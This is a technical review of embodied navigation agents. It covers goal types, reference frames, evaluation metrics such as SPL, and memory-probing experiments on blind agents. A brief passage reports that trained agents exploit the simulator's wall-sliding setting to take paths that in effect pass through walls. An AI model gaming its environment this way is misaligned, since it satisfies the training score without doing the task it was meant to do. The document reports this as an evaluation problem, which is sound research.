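# Point, Object and Image Goals in Embodied Navigation: Reference Frames, Internal Maps and Failures

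## Three ways of giving a navigation agent its goal

Embodied navigation is the study of agents that find their way through a building using only the sensors they carry. The agent may be a wheeled robot or, far more often, a simulated one inside a digital copy of a real house. The goal specification is the form in which the agent is told where to go. Suppose the destination is the kitchen of a house the agent has never entered. In point-goal navigation, the agent receives a pair of coordinates, such as 5 metres forward and 2 metres to the right of its starting position. In object-goal navigation, it receives the name of a category, such as "refrigerator", and any refrigerator in the house will do. In image-goal navigation, it receives a photograph taken in the kitchen and must reach the place where the camera stood.

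All three instructions can bring an agent to the same spot in a kitchen. Arrival alone does not show whether the agent followed a coordinate, recognised a refrigerator, matched its view to the photograph, or did something its designers did not intend, such as following walls until it reached the kitchen. The difference matters when conditions change. A drifting position estimate will mislead an agent that steers by coordinates, while an agent that searches for refrigerators is more likely to mistake a similar-looking cupboard for its goal.

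The names of the first two tasks go back to *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang and colleagues, 2018), the recommendations of a working group formed because navigation papers were using incompatible tasks and scoring rules. The group distinguished PointGoal, ObjectGoal (for example, "refrigerator") and AreaGoal, which asks for a type of room, such as "kitchen". It treated pictures as another way to specify a goal, not as a fourth type, and considered them useful for asking for one specific car instead of any car. It also asked researchers to report how much of a test building the agent had seen beforehand, which is none of it in today's standard versions of the tasks.

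Researchers used image goals before this vocabulary existed. Zhu, Mottaghi and colleagues (2016), in *Target-driven Visual Navigation in Indoor Scenes using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network that took the current camera image and a target picture and had to reach the target's location and viewpoint. Their agent moved on a grid in half-metre steps and 90-degree turns. It had no recurrent memory, only the last four frames, and some of its layers were specific to each scene. Savinov, Dosovitskiy and Koltun (2018), in *Semi-parametric Topological Memory for Navigation*, moved the task to unfamiliar mazes built on the video game Doom, but first gave the agent a five-minute recording of a walk through the maze. The agent used the recording to build a graph of views that stored no distances and linked two views if one directly followed the other or if they looked alike.

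In a later variant, *Instance-Specific Image Goal Navigation* (2022), the photograph shows a particular object, such as a refrigerator. The agent must go to that object rather than to the camera's position, since many camera positions could produce a picture of the same object.

### The standard agent

Most of the agents in the following sections share a design that *How to Train PointGoal Navigation Agents on a (Sample and Compute) Budget* (Wijmans, Essa and Batra, 2020) describes for point goals. A visual encoder, usually a convolutional neural network, turns each camera image (colour, depth or both) into a list of numbers. A goal encoder does the same for the goal. A recurrent network combines both lists with its hidden state from the previous step to produce a new hidden state. The hidden state is the agent's memory, and it starts each episode empty. A policy, often a single layer, then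 turns the new hidden state into a probability for each available action: move forward 0.25 metres, turn left or right by 10 degrees, or stop.

Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf (2025), in *What does really matter in image goal navigation?*, write the image-goal version in three lines. With $o_t$ for the camera image at step $t$, $g$ for the goal picture and $a_{t-1}$ for the previous action,

$$\tilde g_t = \phi(o_t, g), \qquad h_t = f(h_{t-1}, \tilde g_t, a_{t-1}), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(h_t).$$

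Here $\phi$ is the encoder that takes in both pictures, $f$ updates the memory $h_t$, and $\pi$ is the policy. The equations contain no map, so whatever the agent retains about the building has to fit into $h_t$, which in this agent is two layers of 128 numbers.

Reinforcement learning trains all the parts together by trial and error. The agent acts in simulated houses for tens of millions to billions of steps and earns reward, mainly for shortening the remaining path to the goal and for stopping there. An algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the network to make actions that led to more reward more likely. At test time, the agent receives no reward and the buildings are new.

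*SSTG-Nav* (2026), an object-goal system, stores views of a building in a graph of places and uses the language model GPT-5.4 to interpret them. A person can inspect this graph, whereas finding out what the recurrent agent's memory holds takes an experiment.

### Simulators and buildings

Habitat, the simulator that recurs most, loads 3D scans of real buildings and renders what a camera at the agent's position would show. *Habitat* (2019), the paper that introduced it, reports speeds of thousands of images per second, compared with tens for some earlier simulators. This speed makes such long training runs practical. The main alternative, AI2-THOR, first appeared in the paper by Zhu and colleagues. 3D artists designed its rooms, and a branch of it called RoboTHOR has physical copies of some rooms for tests with a real robot.

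Three collections of scans supply most of the buildings. Ieong and Tang (2025), in *Multimodal Perception for Goal-oriented Navigation*, count 90 buildings in Matterport3D, 571 in Gibson and 1,000 in Habitat-Matterport 3D (HM3D). HM3D has about 112,500 square metres of walkable floor, compared with 30,000 in Matterport3D. These collections are still the usual test grounds, and the object-goal experiments in *CSG-Nav* (November 2026) run in Habitat on HM3D and Matterport3D. The Matterport3D set in those experiments has 2,195 episodes in only 11 buildings, so a few unusual floor plans can change a score more than the episode count suggests.

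The difficulty of a test also depends on its list of object categories and on how its starting points and goals are chosen. Earlier object-goal benchmarks had between 6 and 21 categories, mostly large items such as beds and sofas. *HM3D-OVON* (Yokoyama, Ramrakhya and colleagues, 2024) raised the number to 379. When point-goal episodes were drawn at random from Gibson, 37 percent were nearly straight walks. The Habitat team found that these easy episodes inflated every score, so it cut their share to 10 percent.

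### Frames of reference, the position sensor and sliding

Coordinates need a reference frame. An egocentric frame moves and turns with the agent, while an allocentric frame stays fixed to the environment. Point-goal tasks normally use an allocentric frame called the start frame, which lasts for one episode. Its origin is the agent's starting position, and its axes follow the agent's starting heading. In the start frame, the kitchen in the example stays 5 metres forward and 2 metres right, but its egocentric coordinates change as the agent moves and turns. After the agent moves 3 metres forward and turns 90 degrees right, the kitchen is 2 metres ahead and 2 metres to the left.

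A floor plan with one permanent origin would also be allocentric, but it would create a different task. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents without cameras, each in a single building, using that building's permanent coordinates. The agents memorised the shortest paths and reached every goal in that building but none in a new one. The start frame prevents this memorisation because the same kitchen has different coordinates in every episode.

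To use a goal in the start frame, an agent needs to track its own movement. Most point-goal agents do this with a sensor that reports their position and heading relative to the start. The literature calls it GPS+Compass, although it uses no satellites and is usually free of error in simulation. *Habitat* gives the goal coordinates once and adds this sensor rather than refreshing the coordinates at every step, arguing that no real task comes with an oracle that continually provides the direction of the goal. In practice the two approaches are similar, since many agents use the sensor reading to recompute the goal relative to their current position before the network receives it.

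Object-goal agents often carry the same sensor, which shows where they have been but not where to find the target object, such as a refrigerator. The image-goal agent of Monaci and colleagues does not use it.

A simulator setting called sliding comes up several times in this report. When sliding is on, an agent that walks into a wall at an angle glides along it instead of stopping. *ObjectNav Revisited* (Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2020) explains why the organisers of that year's Habitat challenge turned sliding off. Earlier work had found that trained agents exploit it to take paths that in effect cut through walls, and such agents fail badly on a robot whose bump sensor stops it on contact. Habitat still leaves sliding on by default. Monaci and colleagues describe a consensus for turning it off but name published code that leaves it on. The setting has a large effect on the scores of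 image-goal agents.

### When an episode counts as a success

Anderson and colleagues recommended that an agent should have to signal that it has finished by choosing a stop action, and that only its position at that moment should count. Some earlier tests had ended the episode as soon as the agent came near the goal, so an agent could succeed by passing it by chance. The success rate is the share of episodes in which the agent stops close enough to the goal within the step limit. This limit is often 500 steps, though some experiments allow 1,000 or 2,000.

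The distance within which an agent counts as having reached its goal depends on the type of goal. For point goals the limit is usually 0.2 metres, though the original recommendation was twice the agent's width, or 0.4 metres for a typical agent. Habitat measures this as geodesic distance, the length of the shortest walkable path, so that an agent on the wrong side of a wall does not count as having arrived. For image goals the limit is usually 1 metre from the camera's position.

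Success is harder to define for objects, which are not single points. Batra and colleagues proposed that the agent must stop within 1 metre of the object's surface, at a place where the object is visible, and they allowed two readings of "visible". Under the strict reading, which Deitke, Batra and colleagues (2022) give as the general rule in *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop*, the object must appear in the agent's camera image. Under the lenient reading, the object only has to be visible if the camera were turned on the spot. Habitat's scoring follows the lenient reading, and *OpenFrontier* (2026) still quotes it. *Stubborn* (2022) likewise notes that the agent need not face the object when it stops. An agent can therefore succeed with its back to the object, so success under this rule is weak evidence that the agent recognised anything.

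The success rate ignores wasted walking. For that reason nearly every paper also reports SPL, success weighted by path length, which Anderson and colleagues introduced. Each episode receives a score between 0 and 1,

$$\text{score} = S \times \frac{L}{\max(L, P)},$$

and SPL is the average of these scores over all test episodes. $S$ is 1 if the episode succeeds and 0 if it fails, $L$ is the length of the shortest path and $P$ the length of the path the agent took. For object goals, $L$ is the distance to the nearest instance, so an agent that passes over a nearby chair and stops at a distant one succeeds with a low score.

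Suppose an agent runs four point-goal episodes, each with a shortest path of 10 metres. In the first it walks exactly 10 metres and scores 1. In the second it walks 12.5 metres and scores 0.8, and in the third it walks 20 metres and scores 0.5. In the fourth it walks straight towards the goal but stops 0.3 metres short, which counts as a failure and scores 0. The success rate is 75 percent and the SPL is 2.3/4, or 0.575. Under the 1-metre limit for image goals, the fourth episode would also have counted, raising the success rate to 100 percent and the SPL to 0.825. Scores for different goal types are therefore not comparable unless the stopping rules match.

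In an appendix, Wijmans and colleagues print "min" in the SPL formula where it should be "max". With "min", every success would count in full however long the detour, so SPL would about equal the success rate. The SPL they report for their agents is far below the success rate, so the error appears to be only in the printed formula.

SPL has its own weaknesses, several of which Batra and colleagues list. An agent that crosses 30 metres of house and stops just outside the limit scores zero, the same as one that never moves. Turning on the spot does not lower the score, so an agent searching for an object benefits from being able to look all the way round every room without penalty. Long routes also leave more room for detours than short ones, which makes it hard to compare SPL figures from datasets with different typical distances.

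### Looking inside the agent

These scores describe where an agent went. Researchers mostly use two tools to find out what it computed on the way, and both have limits.

A decoder, or probe, is a separate model trained to predict some fact about the world from the agent's frozen activations. For example, one might record the agent's memory at the end of many episodes and train a decoder to produce an occupancy map (a top-down grid of where the agent can walk) from each recording. If the maps are accurate in new buildings, the memory carries information about the layout. However, some of the accuracy may come from the decoder itself, which was trained on many houses and can predict that a corridor with one wall has another wall opposite.

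An agent's memory can contain information that does not affect what the agent does. A recurrent network that receives its position at every step will carry traces of it forward whether or not the policy depends on them. The usual control is to repeat the decoding on a network with random weights, moved along the same paths. Wijmans and colleagues did this for an agent with a depth camera, and on one of their two accuracy measures, the random network's memory yielded better maps than the trained network's. A random network has learned nothing about navigation, so what a decoder finds in its memory cannot come from learning to navigate. A failed decoding is also inconclusive, since the memory may hold the layout in a form the decoder was not built to extract, such as a sparse graph of places.

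An ablation tests for use more directly. The experimenter disables chosen units or inputs and observes how the agent's behaviour changes. If the agent can no longer find the kitchen, it depended on them in some way. But the damaged agent is in a condition it never met in training, and it may fail for that reason alone. When Wijmans and colleagues limited a trained agent's memory to its most recent steps, the agent performed worse than agents trained under that limit from the start, so part of its loss came from the unfamiliar condition rather than the missing information. An ablation that changes nothing is also hard to interpret, because another input, often the camera, may compensate for the disabled part.

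## What each kind of goal leaves the agent to compute

At every step, an agent's choice to move, turn or stop depends on where the goal is relative to its own body and on which way is open. Coordinates come close to giving the goal's relative position, but a category name or photograph doesn't give it at the start of an episode. With all three kinds of goal, the agent must work out which way is open.

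### From the start frame to the agent's own frame

Let $g$ be the goal's coordinates in the start frame, $p$ the agent's current position and $\theta$ its heading, counted anticlockwise from the direction it faced at the start. The $x$ axis points forward and the $y$ axis points left. The goal in the agent's egocentric frame is then

$$e = R(-\theta)\,(g - p) = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\theta & \sin\theta \\ -\sin\theta & \cos\theta \end{pmatrix} (g - p).$$

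The subtraction moves the origin to the agent, and the rotation $R(-\theta)$ turns the axes to match its heading.

Suppose the goal is at (5, 2), 5 metres ahead of the start and 2 metres to the left. The agent walks 3 metres forward, to (3, 0), and turns 90 degrees left. The difference $g - p$ is (2, 2), and rotating it by −90 degrees gives (2, −2). The goal is now 2 metres ahead of the agent and 2 metres to its right. Without the rotation, the agent would read (2, 2) as ahead and to the left, and would turn the wrong way.

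Sign conventions differ between papers. Wijmans and colleagues, in their study of training budgets, treat the second coordinate as positive to the right, so their (5, 2) is on the other side of the agent and the rotation changes sign. Many agents also receive the egocentric goal as a distance and a bearing, here 2.83 metres and 45 degrees to the right. The bearing jumps from 180 to −180 degrees when the goal passes directly behind the agent, so two nearly identical situations produce very different inputs. One agent in the same study avoids this jump by using the cosine and sine of the bearing as inputs instead.

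### Three inputs under the name "point goal"

Papers that describe a point-goal agent may mean any of three inputs, and each leaves the network a different amount of this work.

Some agents, such as the blind agents of Wijmans and colleagues, receive the start-frame goal, their position and their heading as separate numbers. The network must then learn to convert the goal into the agent's current frame. A single layer can do the subtraction, which is a weighted sum, but the rotation multiplies coordinates by the sine and cosine of the heading, which a weighted sum of the inputs cannot do. The conversion needs no memory because the network receives all the necessary inputs at every step.

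Other agents receive $e$ itself, which ordinary code has already computed. *DD-PPO* (Wijmans, Kadian and colleagues, 2019), which trained point-goal agents for 2.5 billion steps, used this input. The label "GPS+Compass" can refer to either $e$ or separate coordinates. The documentation for AI Habitat, the project behind the simulator, lists one sensor for position, one for heading and a third, with GPS and compass in its name, that returns the goal in the robot's own frame. A network given $e$ does not have to learn geometry or remember a position, but it can still receive values outside its training range. In *IndoorSim-to-OutdoorReal*, Truong, Zitkovich and colleagues (2023) trained a policy on indoor routes averaging about 8 metres, and it did not cope with more distant goals outdoors until they replaced the distance with its logarithm.

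In the hardest version, the agent receives the start-frame goal but no reliable position. It then has to work out its own movement from what it sees and does. If the agent moves by $m$, measured in its own frame, and then turns left by $\delta$, the egocentric goal changes to

$$e_{t+1} = R(-\delta)\,(e_t - m).$$

Remembering two numbers would be enough to keep track of the goal if $m$ and $\delta$ were exact, but counting actions does not give their exact values. *Habitat* points out that a forward action of 0.25 metres can end somewhere else when the agent touches a wall, even in a simulator without motor noise. The errors also accumulate. If the heading estimate is off by 2 degrees, walking 10 metres straight ahead leaves the agent 35 centimetres from its estimated position, which exceeds the usual stopping limit of 0.2 metres.

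*DD-PPO* compared agents with and without the position-and-heading sensor. With the sensor and a colour camera, the agent reached an SPL of 0.929 in new buildings, and 100 million training steps were enough for about 90 percent of its final performance. Without the sensor, its SPL was 0 after 100 million steps and 0.15 after 2.5 billion. This shows that reinforcement learning alone did not readily teach the agent to track its own position and heading. These results are from 2019, and later agents that estimate their movement from camera images do much better without the sensor.

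### A direction is not a route

Anderson and colleagues call the point-goal task trivial in an empty environment, since the agent can turn towards the goal and walk straight to it. If walls block the way, the agent has to find a route around them.

Suppose the goal is 2 metres straight ahead, a wall stands halfway, and the only door is 4 metres to the left along the wall. The straight-line distance is 2 metres, but the geodesic distance is about 8.2 metres, with 4.1 metres to the door and 4.1 metres from the door to the goal. As the agent walks to the door, its straight-line distance to the goal grows from 2 to 4.1 metres. An agent that only tried to reduce this distance would press against the wall and stay there. The displacement (2, 0) would also be the same if the door were on the right, so the agent needs a camera, a memory of earlier attempts or a good guess about the building to choose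 a side.

The ratio of geodesic to straight-line distance, here about 4, is a common measure of an episode's difficulty. *Habitat* tested how well an agent can navigate by the goal's direction alone, using a hand-written program called the goal follower. With no camera or memory, the program turns until it faces within 15 degrees of the goal, walks forward, and stops within 0.2 metres. It reached 23 percent of the goals in Gibson and 12 percent in Matterport3D. Its SPL equalled its success rate in both collections, so when it reached a goal, it had taken almost the shortest path. Only about a tenth of the Gibson episodes were nearly straight walks, so it probably got past some obstacles by sliding along walls. A trained agent in the same experiment, also without a camera but with a recurrent memory, reached 62 percent of the goals in Gibson and 35 percent in Matterport3D.

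Cameras matter most on long routes. In *DD-PPO*, a blind agent with only the position-and-heading sensor managed short trips, but on routes of 20 to 25 metres its SPL was 0.3, compared with 0.95 for an agent that also had a depth camera. The best agent with a depth camera came within 3 to 5 percent of the shortest possible paths in buildings it had never entered. The displacement to the goal cannot explain this near-optimal performance. The paper's hypothesis is that the agent had learned how homes and offices are typically laid out. The blind agent's results suggest that on long routes this knowledge helps little without a view of the free space ahead.

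Truong and colleagues separated direction from route more directly in outdoor tests with Spot, a four-legged robot. Their basic policy received a depth image and the distance and heading to the goal. On routes of hundreds of metres, it made a little progress and then got stuck around obstacles. A second policy also received a rough hand-drawn map that omitted whole buildings but marked a few useful openings, and it completed such routes without a collision. In simulated indoor tests, the map policy performed only as well as a policy without a map when its map was blank. Outdoors, the basic policy had the correct displacement to the goal but lacked information about how to get around the obstacles.

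### A category names places the agent has yet to find

An agent given the object goal "refrigerator" can stop near any refrigerator in the building, but it starts without coordinates for any of them. Anderson and colleagues note that the agent has to use prior knowledge of what a refrigerator looks like and where people tend to put one. It therefore has to search the building, recognise a refrigerator, and decide when it is close enough to stop.

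The difficulty of the search depends on how many instances of the goal category are present. Batra and colleagues report about four instances of each category in the Habitat challenge's buildings and about one in the RoboTHOR challenge's rooms. More instances make it easier to find one, but the agent still doesn't know which is nearest. If one refrigerator is 6 metres away on the left and another is 15 metres away on the right, an agent that walks directly to the farther one gets an SPL of 6/15, or 0.4, even if nothing in view at the start favoured the left. Some of the SPL lost in object-goal navigation comes from not having seen the building, and better recognition cannot recover it.

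The type of goal also affects how the agent decides when to stop. A point-goal agent with a good sensor can stop when its distance to the goal falls below 0.2 metres. An object-goal agent has to judge from images both what the object is and how far away its surface is, and a wrong stop ends the episode. Small error rates add up during a long search. If a recogniser mistook something for a refrigerator in 1 percent of views, and these errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 views would be 63 percent. Real errors are not independent because successive views overlap, but the risk is still a good reason to check a candidate from several angles before stopping, which requires the agent to remember where the candidate was.

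### A picture fixes a pose that the agent cannot yet compute

A photograph is more specific than a category because it determines a pose, the position and direction of the camera that took it. On a flat floor with a level camera, this pose is three numbers, two for position and one for heading. Monaci and colleagues accordingly divide image-goal navigation into two skills, moving through the building and comparing the current view with the goal picture to get directional information.

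The comparison can give the relative pose only if the two views overlap. When they do, the same corner of a table appears at different places in the two pictures, and enough such matches determine how the camera moved between them. In *Last-Mile Embodied Visual Navigation* (2022), a neural network finds distinctive points in both pictures and matches them. The agent's depth camera measures the distances to the points in its own view, and a standard geometric method called perspective-n-point computes the relative pose. The distances matter because matched points alone determine the direction of the movement but not its length, unless the size of something in the scene is known.

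When the relative pose is known, the image goal becomes a point goal. If the comparison places the goal camera at $e$ in the agent's frame, its start-frame position is

$$g = p + R(\theta)\,e,$$

which is the earlier conversion in reverse. An agent at (3, 0), facing 90 degrees left, that finds the goal camera 2 metres ahead and 2 metres to its right can store the goal as (5, 2) and walk there even if a door frame blocks the view on the way.

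Until the agent's view overlaps with the goal picture, the picture gives no direction. An agent in the hallway with a photograph of the kitchen can at most infer that it should look for a kitchen, as an object-goal agent would. Even an agent standing exactly where the photograph was taken could see none of the same surfaces if it faced the opposite way. Several systems therefore control the agent differently before and after the views overlap. *Last-Mile Embodied Visual Navigation* switches from exploring to pose estimation when they overlap, and it can switch back. *RSRNav* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three situations. The agent should turn or explore when its view is unrelated to the goal, approach when the view contains something from the goal picture, and make fine adjustments when the view is close to the goal.

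*AnyImageNav* (Deng, Yuan and Fang, 2026) explicitly switches from searching to computing where the goal picture was taken. While searching, the agent scores how similar each view is to the picture and uses the scores to choose which unexplored area to visit next. Only when the similarity passes a threshold does a geometric model compare the picture with the agent's recent views, and if the model's confidence is low, the agent resumes exploring. The agent stopped successfully in 93.1 percent of episodes in Gibson, and in 82.6 percent of episodes in HM3D with pictures of particular objects. It located where the picture was taken to within 0.27 and 0.21 metres on average, respectively. The agent receives depth and its own exact pose, so it never has to estimate its position while searching.

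Some goal pictures determine a pose in principle but show too little for the agent to work it out. *Instance-Specific Image Goal Navigation* argues that pictures taken at random places often show a bare wall or a hallway, which could match many parts of a building. Pictures centred on one object reduce this problem, but the agent must then tell apart objects, such as two beds, that an object-goal agent may treat as equivalent.

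### Location information in the training reward

The observations of these agents differ a great deal, but the reward is nearly the same for most of them. With $d_t$ for the geodesic distance to the goal after step $t$,

$$r_t = K\,S_t - (d_t - d_{t-1}) - \lambda.$$

$S_t$ is 1 if the agent stops successfully at step $t$ and 0 otherwise, $K$ is the success bonus, and $\lambda$ is a small penalty for every step. *Habitat* used $K = 10$ and $\lambda = 0.01$ for point goals, and Monaci and colleagues used the same values for image goals. The blind agents had a bonus of 2.5 and a step penalty of 0.001. *DD-PPO* rewarded short paths directly by multiplying its bonus of 2.5 by the episode's SPL score.

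Over an episode of $T$ steps, the distance terms cancel except for the first and the last, so the total reward is $K S + (d_0 - d_T) - \lambda T$, where $S$ marks whether the episode succeeded. For a goal 10 metres away, the total for a successful episode is about 19 after 100 steps and about 15 after 500 steps with the *Habitat* values. With the blind agents' values, the totals are 12.4 and 12. A detour lowers the total only a little, although training also discounts later rewards, which gives the agent some further incentive to arrive early.

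The reward contains information that the observation may lack. In the wall example, where the door is 4 metres to the left, a step of 0.25 metres to the left earns 0.23 and a step to the right earns −0.25. The two steps change the goal's displacement by equal and opposite amounts, so the displacement does not indicate where the door is. The simulator computes these rewards from the complete floor plan and the true position of the goal.

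For image goals, there is a wider gap between what the agent receives in a test and what is used to train it. In *Memory-Augmented Reinforcement Learning for Image-Goal Navigation* (2021), Mezghani, Sukhbaatar and colleagues gave their agent only colour images, with no depth or position. They even trained the part that recognises visited places without position data, by treating two views as close together if a randomly moving agent had seen them within ten steps of each other. But the navigation reward in training was the decrease in true distance to the goal, so a step towards the goal raised the reward even when the goal photograph and the current view had nothing in common.

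At test time, the reward affects the agent only through the weights it shaped during training. Those weights can hold general habits, such as heading for a doorway when nothing in view matches the picture. They can also hold facts about the training buildings, such as which room contains a certain sofa, that are useless elsewhere. The results of the first agent trained for *Instance-Specific Image Goal Navigation* are consistent with learning such facts. After 3.5 billion steps, it did well in its training buildings but succeeded in only 5.5 percent of episodes in new ones, even with a depth camera and the position-and-heading sensor. Poor recognition of unfamiliar objects could also explain this, so the figure does not prove memorisation. It does show that knowing its own exact position helps an agent little when it doesn't know the goal's position.

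### What each agent should need to remember

The geometry leads to testable predictions. Every agent in an unfamiliar building should benefit from remembering obstacles and dead ends, since no goal specification includes a route. The table lists what else each agent should need. An agent would contradict the table if it reliably reached distant coordinates with neither a position sensor nor a running estimate of where the goal lay. Finding a position estimate in an agent that receives its position at every step would not contradict it, because a memory may contain more than the agent needs.

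| Goal and input | What memory should hold, besides obstacles and dead ends | Where the agent should fail |
|---|---|---|
| Start-frame coordinates, with position and heading | Nothing more for direction | Long detours; errors in the sensor or in the learned conversion |
| Coordinates already converted to the egocentric frame | Nothing more for direction | Long detours; errors in the sensor; goals much farther away than in training |
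| Start-frame coordinates without reliable position | A running estimate of the agent's own movement or of the goal's egocentric position | Stops in the wrong place, more often after long routes and collisions |
| Object category | Areas already searched; the location of a possible target | Rooms left unsearched at the step limit; stops at look-alikes; targets passed unrecognised |
| Image of a place | Areas already searched; the goal's pose after a match | Bare walls and repetitive corridors; approaches from which the views barely overlap |
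| Image of a particular object | Areas already searched; candidates already rejected; the target's location after a match | Stops at another object of the same category |

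## Experiments with blind agents given coordinates

An agent that receives its goal, position and heading at every step can always work out the goal's direction, but it still lacks a route, which a camera would often show. Wijmans and colleagues removed the camera to test whether an agent trained only to reach goals forms a map of the building in its memory. A blind agent can find a wall only by walking into it, so to get around a building it must rely on its memory of the episode or on habits acquired in training. The paper won an Outstanding Paper Award in 2023 at ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

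### The agents and their scores

At each step the agent receives the goal in the start frame, its exact position in the same frame, its heading and its own previous action. It also receives the distance to the goal, capped at 0.5 metres so that it changes only within the last half metre. Wijmans and colleagues added this input because their agents did not learn to stop reliably without it. The agent could compute the distance from the goal and its position, but receiving it directly makes stopping easy, since the agent only has to stop once the number falls below 0.2. The agent's success rate is therefore much stronger evidence of how well it finds its way than of how well it judges arrival.

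The network is a three-layer LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network whose units each carry two values from step to step. With 512 units per layer, its memory holds 3,072 numbers, and the design does not arrange them like a floor plan. The agents trained for about 2 billion steps in 483 buildings. The test consisted of 1,008 episodes in 18 Matterport3D buildings not used in training. The shortest paths were up to 30 metres long, and nearly straight ones were excluded. Each episode could last 2,000 steps, four times the common limit.

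The blind agents reached 95.1 percent of the goals, with an SPL of 62.9 (0.629 on the scale from 0 to 1). In earlier work, an agent with a depth camera reached a similar 94.0 percent but took more direct paths, with an SPL of 83.0. The blind agent in *Habitat* had reached only 35 percent of its goals in Matterport3D. Longer training and the generous step limit probably both contributed to the improvement.

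Wijmans and colleagues compared the agent's SPL with that of the "Bug" algorithm, a hand-written method that needs only a position sensor. Bug turns towards the goal and walks until it meets a wall, then follows the wall until it has got round the obstacle. Its weakness is choosing whether to go left or right at the wall, so the experimenters gave it an oracle that always picked the better direction. This "clairvoyant" Bug reached every goal, but with an SPL of only 46. The trained agent took much more direct paths without an oracle, but failed on about one trip in twenty.

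The agent therefore does more than Bug, but it doesn't necessarily have a map of the particular building. Training in hundreds of buildings could have taught it general rules, such as how far a wall usually runs before a door.

The trained agents follow walls, spending most of an episode close to one even though the reward favours short paths. Wijmans and colleagues suggest that touching walls is the only way for a blind agent to explore an unknown building. To test whether wall-following depends on the building being unknown, they looked at the agents described earlier, which had memorised the paths of a single building from its permanent coordinates and failed everywhere else. Those agents, which had an average SPL of 99 in training, did not follow walls.

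This control changed both the number of buildings and the coordinate frame, so it does not separate their effects. It does show that a blind agent can store a building's routes in its weights by training there. The main agents cannot have learned the test buildings this way. They start each episode with an empty memory, and any information about the building has to enter it during the episode.

### Collisions and the length of memory

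Following a wall requires some record of having hit it. These agents have no bump sensor, but they can infer a collision when a forward move changes the position reading by less than the usual 0.25 metres. Wijmans and colleagues trained a linear decoder, which only computes a weighted sum of the memory's values, to predict whether the last action had caused a collision, and it was right 98 percent of the time. They then retrained it with a penalty that pushes most weights towards zero and kept the ten values, out of 3,072, with the largest weights. Those ten were enough for 96 percent accuracy. A two-dimensional plot of the ten values across the agent's actions showed four clusters, one for collisions, one for free forward moves and two for turns.

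The paper compares the decoder's 98 percent accuracy with 50 percent for random guessing. That is a weak baseline if collisions are rare, because a decoder that always answered "no collision" would also beat it. Wijmans and colleagues did not disable the ten units to see whether wall-following broke down. The behaviour plausibly depends on them, since an agent can only notice a blocked move by comparing its current position with an earlier one held in memory.

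An agent could remember its last collision with only a very short memory. To test how far back the useful memory goes, the experimenters rebuilt it at every step from only the last $k$ observations, starting from zeros. With $k = 1$, the agent almost never reached its goal. Performance improved until $k$ reached about 1,000 steps. In 1,000 steps the agent covers 89.1 metres on average, the same distance as 356 unobstructed forward moves, so most of its steps are turns or collisions.

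Part of this loss comes from the unfamiliar condition, since agents trained with a short memory from the start did better. But even with a memory of 256 steps, the longest that was practical to train, these agents did not match an agent with unlimited memory. This is good evidence that unrestricted agents use information more than 256 steps old, though the evidence for the figure of 1,000 steps is weaker.

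Neither version of the test shows what the old information is. It could be the layout of the rooms, or just the side on which the agent had decided to pass an obstacle. A wall-following agent that lost this fact halfway around the obstacle would turn back.

### Giving one agent's memory to another

A more informative experiment tests what the agent can use its memory for. It was inspired by Emil Menzel's 1973 study, in which a person carried a chimpanzee around and showed it where food was hidden. When the chimpanzee was free to collect the food, it took shortcuts instead of retracing the route.

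In the version for agents, a blind agent walks from a start S to a target T in an unfamiliar building. The experimenters then copy its final memory, all 3,072 numbers, into a second blind agent, the recipient. The recipient starts at S, facing the way the first agent faced when it reached T, and must also reach T. Both agents have the same design, sensors and reward. The recipient also uses the first agent's start frame, so S and T have the same coordinates for both.

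The recipient was trained separately over many such handovers and could learn to use another agent's memory. This training did not change the first agent, so the first agent's memory served only its own trip. Anything in that memory that helps the recipient is there because it helped the first agent or was left over from the journey.

The recipient reached an SPL of 85.0, compared with 62.9 for the first agent. Wijmans and colleagues note that this is about as good as the best agents with cameras, and conclude that a blind agent's memories are as valuable as vision. The comparison somewhat overstates the value of the memory, because the recipient had information from a complete earlier trip through the building, while the agents with cameras were seeing it for the first time.

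Two control recipients, trained in the same way, show how much of the improvement comes from the memory. One started with an empty memory, and the other received the memory of a network with random weights that had been led along the first agent's path. The paper reports that the trained memory gave an SPL 13 points higher than both controls, which implies that the controls scored about 72.

| Recipient's initial memory | SPL from S to T | Detour removal, S to T | Detour removal, T to S |
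|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | about 72 | 0.21 m | 0.21 m |
| From an untrained network led along the same path | about 72 | 0.23 m | 0.25 m |
| From the trained first agent | 85.0 | 0.52 m | 0.51 m |

A recipient with an empty memory has no more information than the first agent had, yet its SPL was about 9 points higher. Part of the difference arises because the experiment leaves out the 5 percent of episodes in which the first agent never arrived. Without those failures, the first agent's SPL would have been about 66. The paper does not explain the other 6 points. The recipient's initial heading might help a little, since it reveals the direction from which the first agent reached T, although Wijmans and colleagues think it does not help the recipient choose its first move. The memory's contribution is therefore better estimated at 13 points than at 22. The trained memory also raised the success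 rate by 4 points over both controls.

The untrained network's memory is the more informative control because that network received the same position readings along the same path, and its memory must have retained traces of them. But a recipient trained on such memories did no better than one with no memory. The recipient therefore benefits from something the first agent learned to store, not from an automatic by-product of running position readings through an LSTM.

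### Shortcuts and the return trip

Recipients can save distance in two ways, by leaving out the first agent's detours and by crossing places where it never went. Wijmans and colleagues measured both by comparing the two paths. For paths $A$ and $B$, they computed the average distance from a point on $A$ to the nearest point on $B$,

$$D(A, B) = \frac{1}{|A|} \sum_{a \in A} \min_{b \in B} d(a, b),$$

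where $d$ is the geodesic distance and $|A|$ is the number of points on $A$. This measure depends on the order of the paths. Suppose the first agent wanders into a side room and comes back, and the recipient walks straight past the door. The points in the side room are far from the recipient's path, so $D(\text{first}, \text{recipient})$ is large. Every point on the recipient's path is close to the first agent's path, so $D(\text{recipient}, \text{first})$ is small. The difference between the two is the "detour removal" in the table, and it more than doubled with the trained memory.

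The experimenters labelled 216 episodes by hand and found that 62 percent contained at least one detour, which they defined as a stretch of path that roughly forms a loop. The average detour took 101 steps and covered 8.23 metres.

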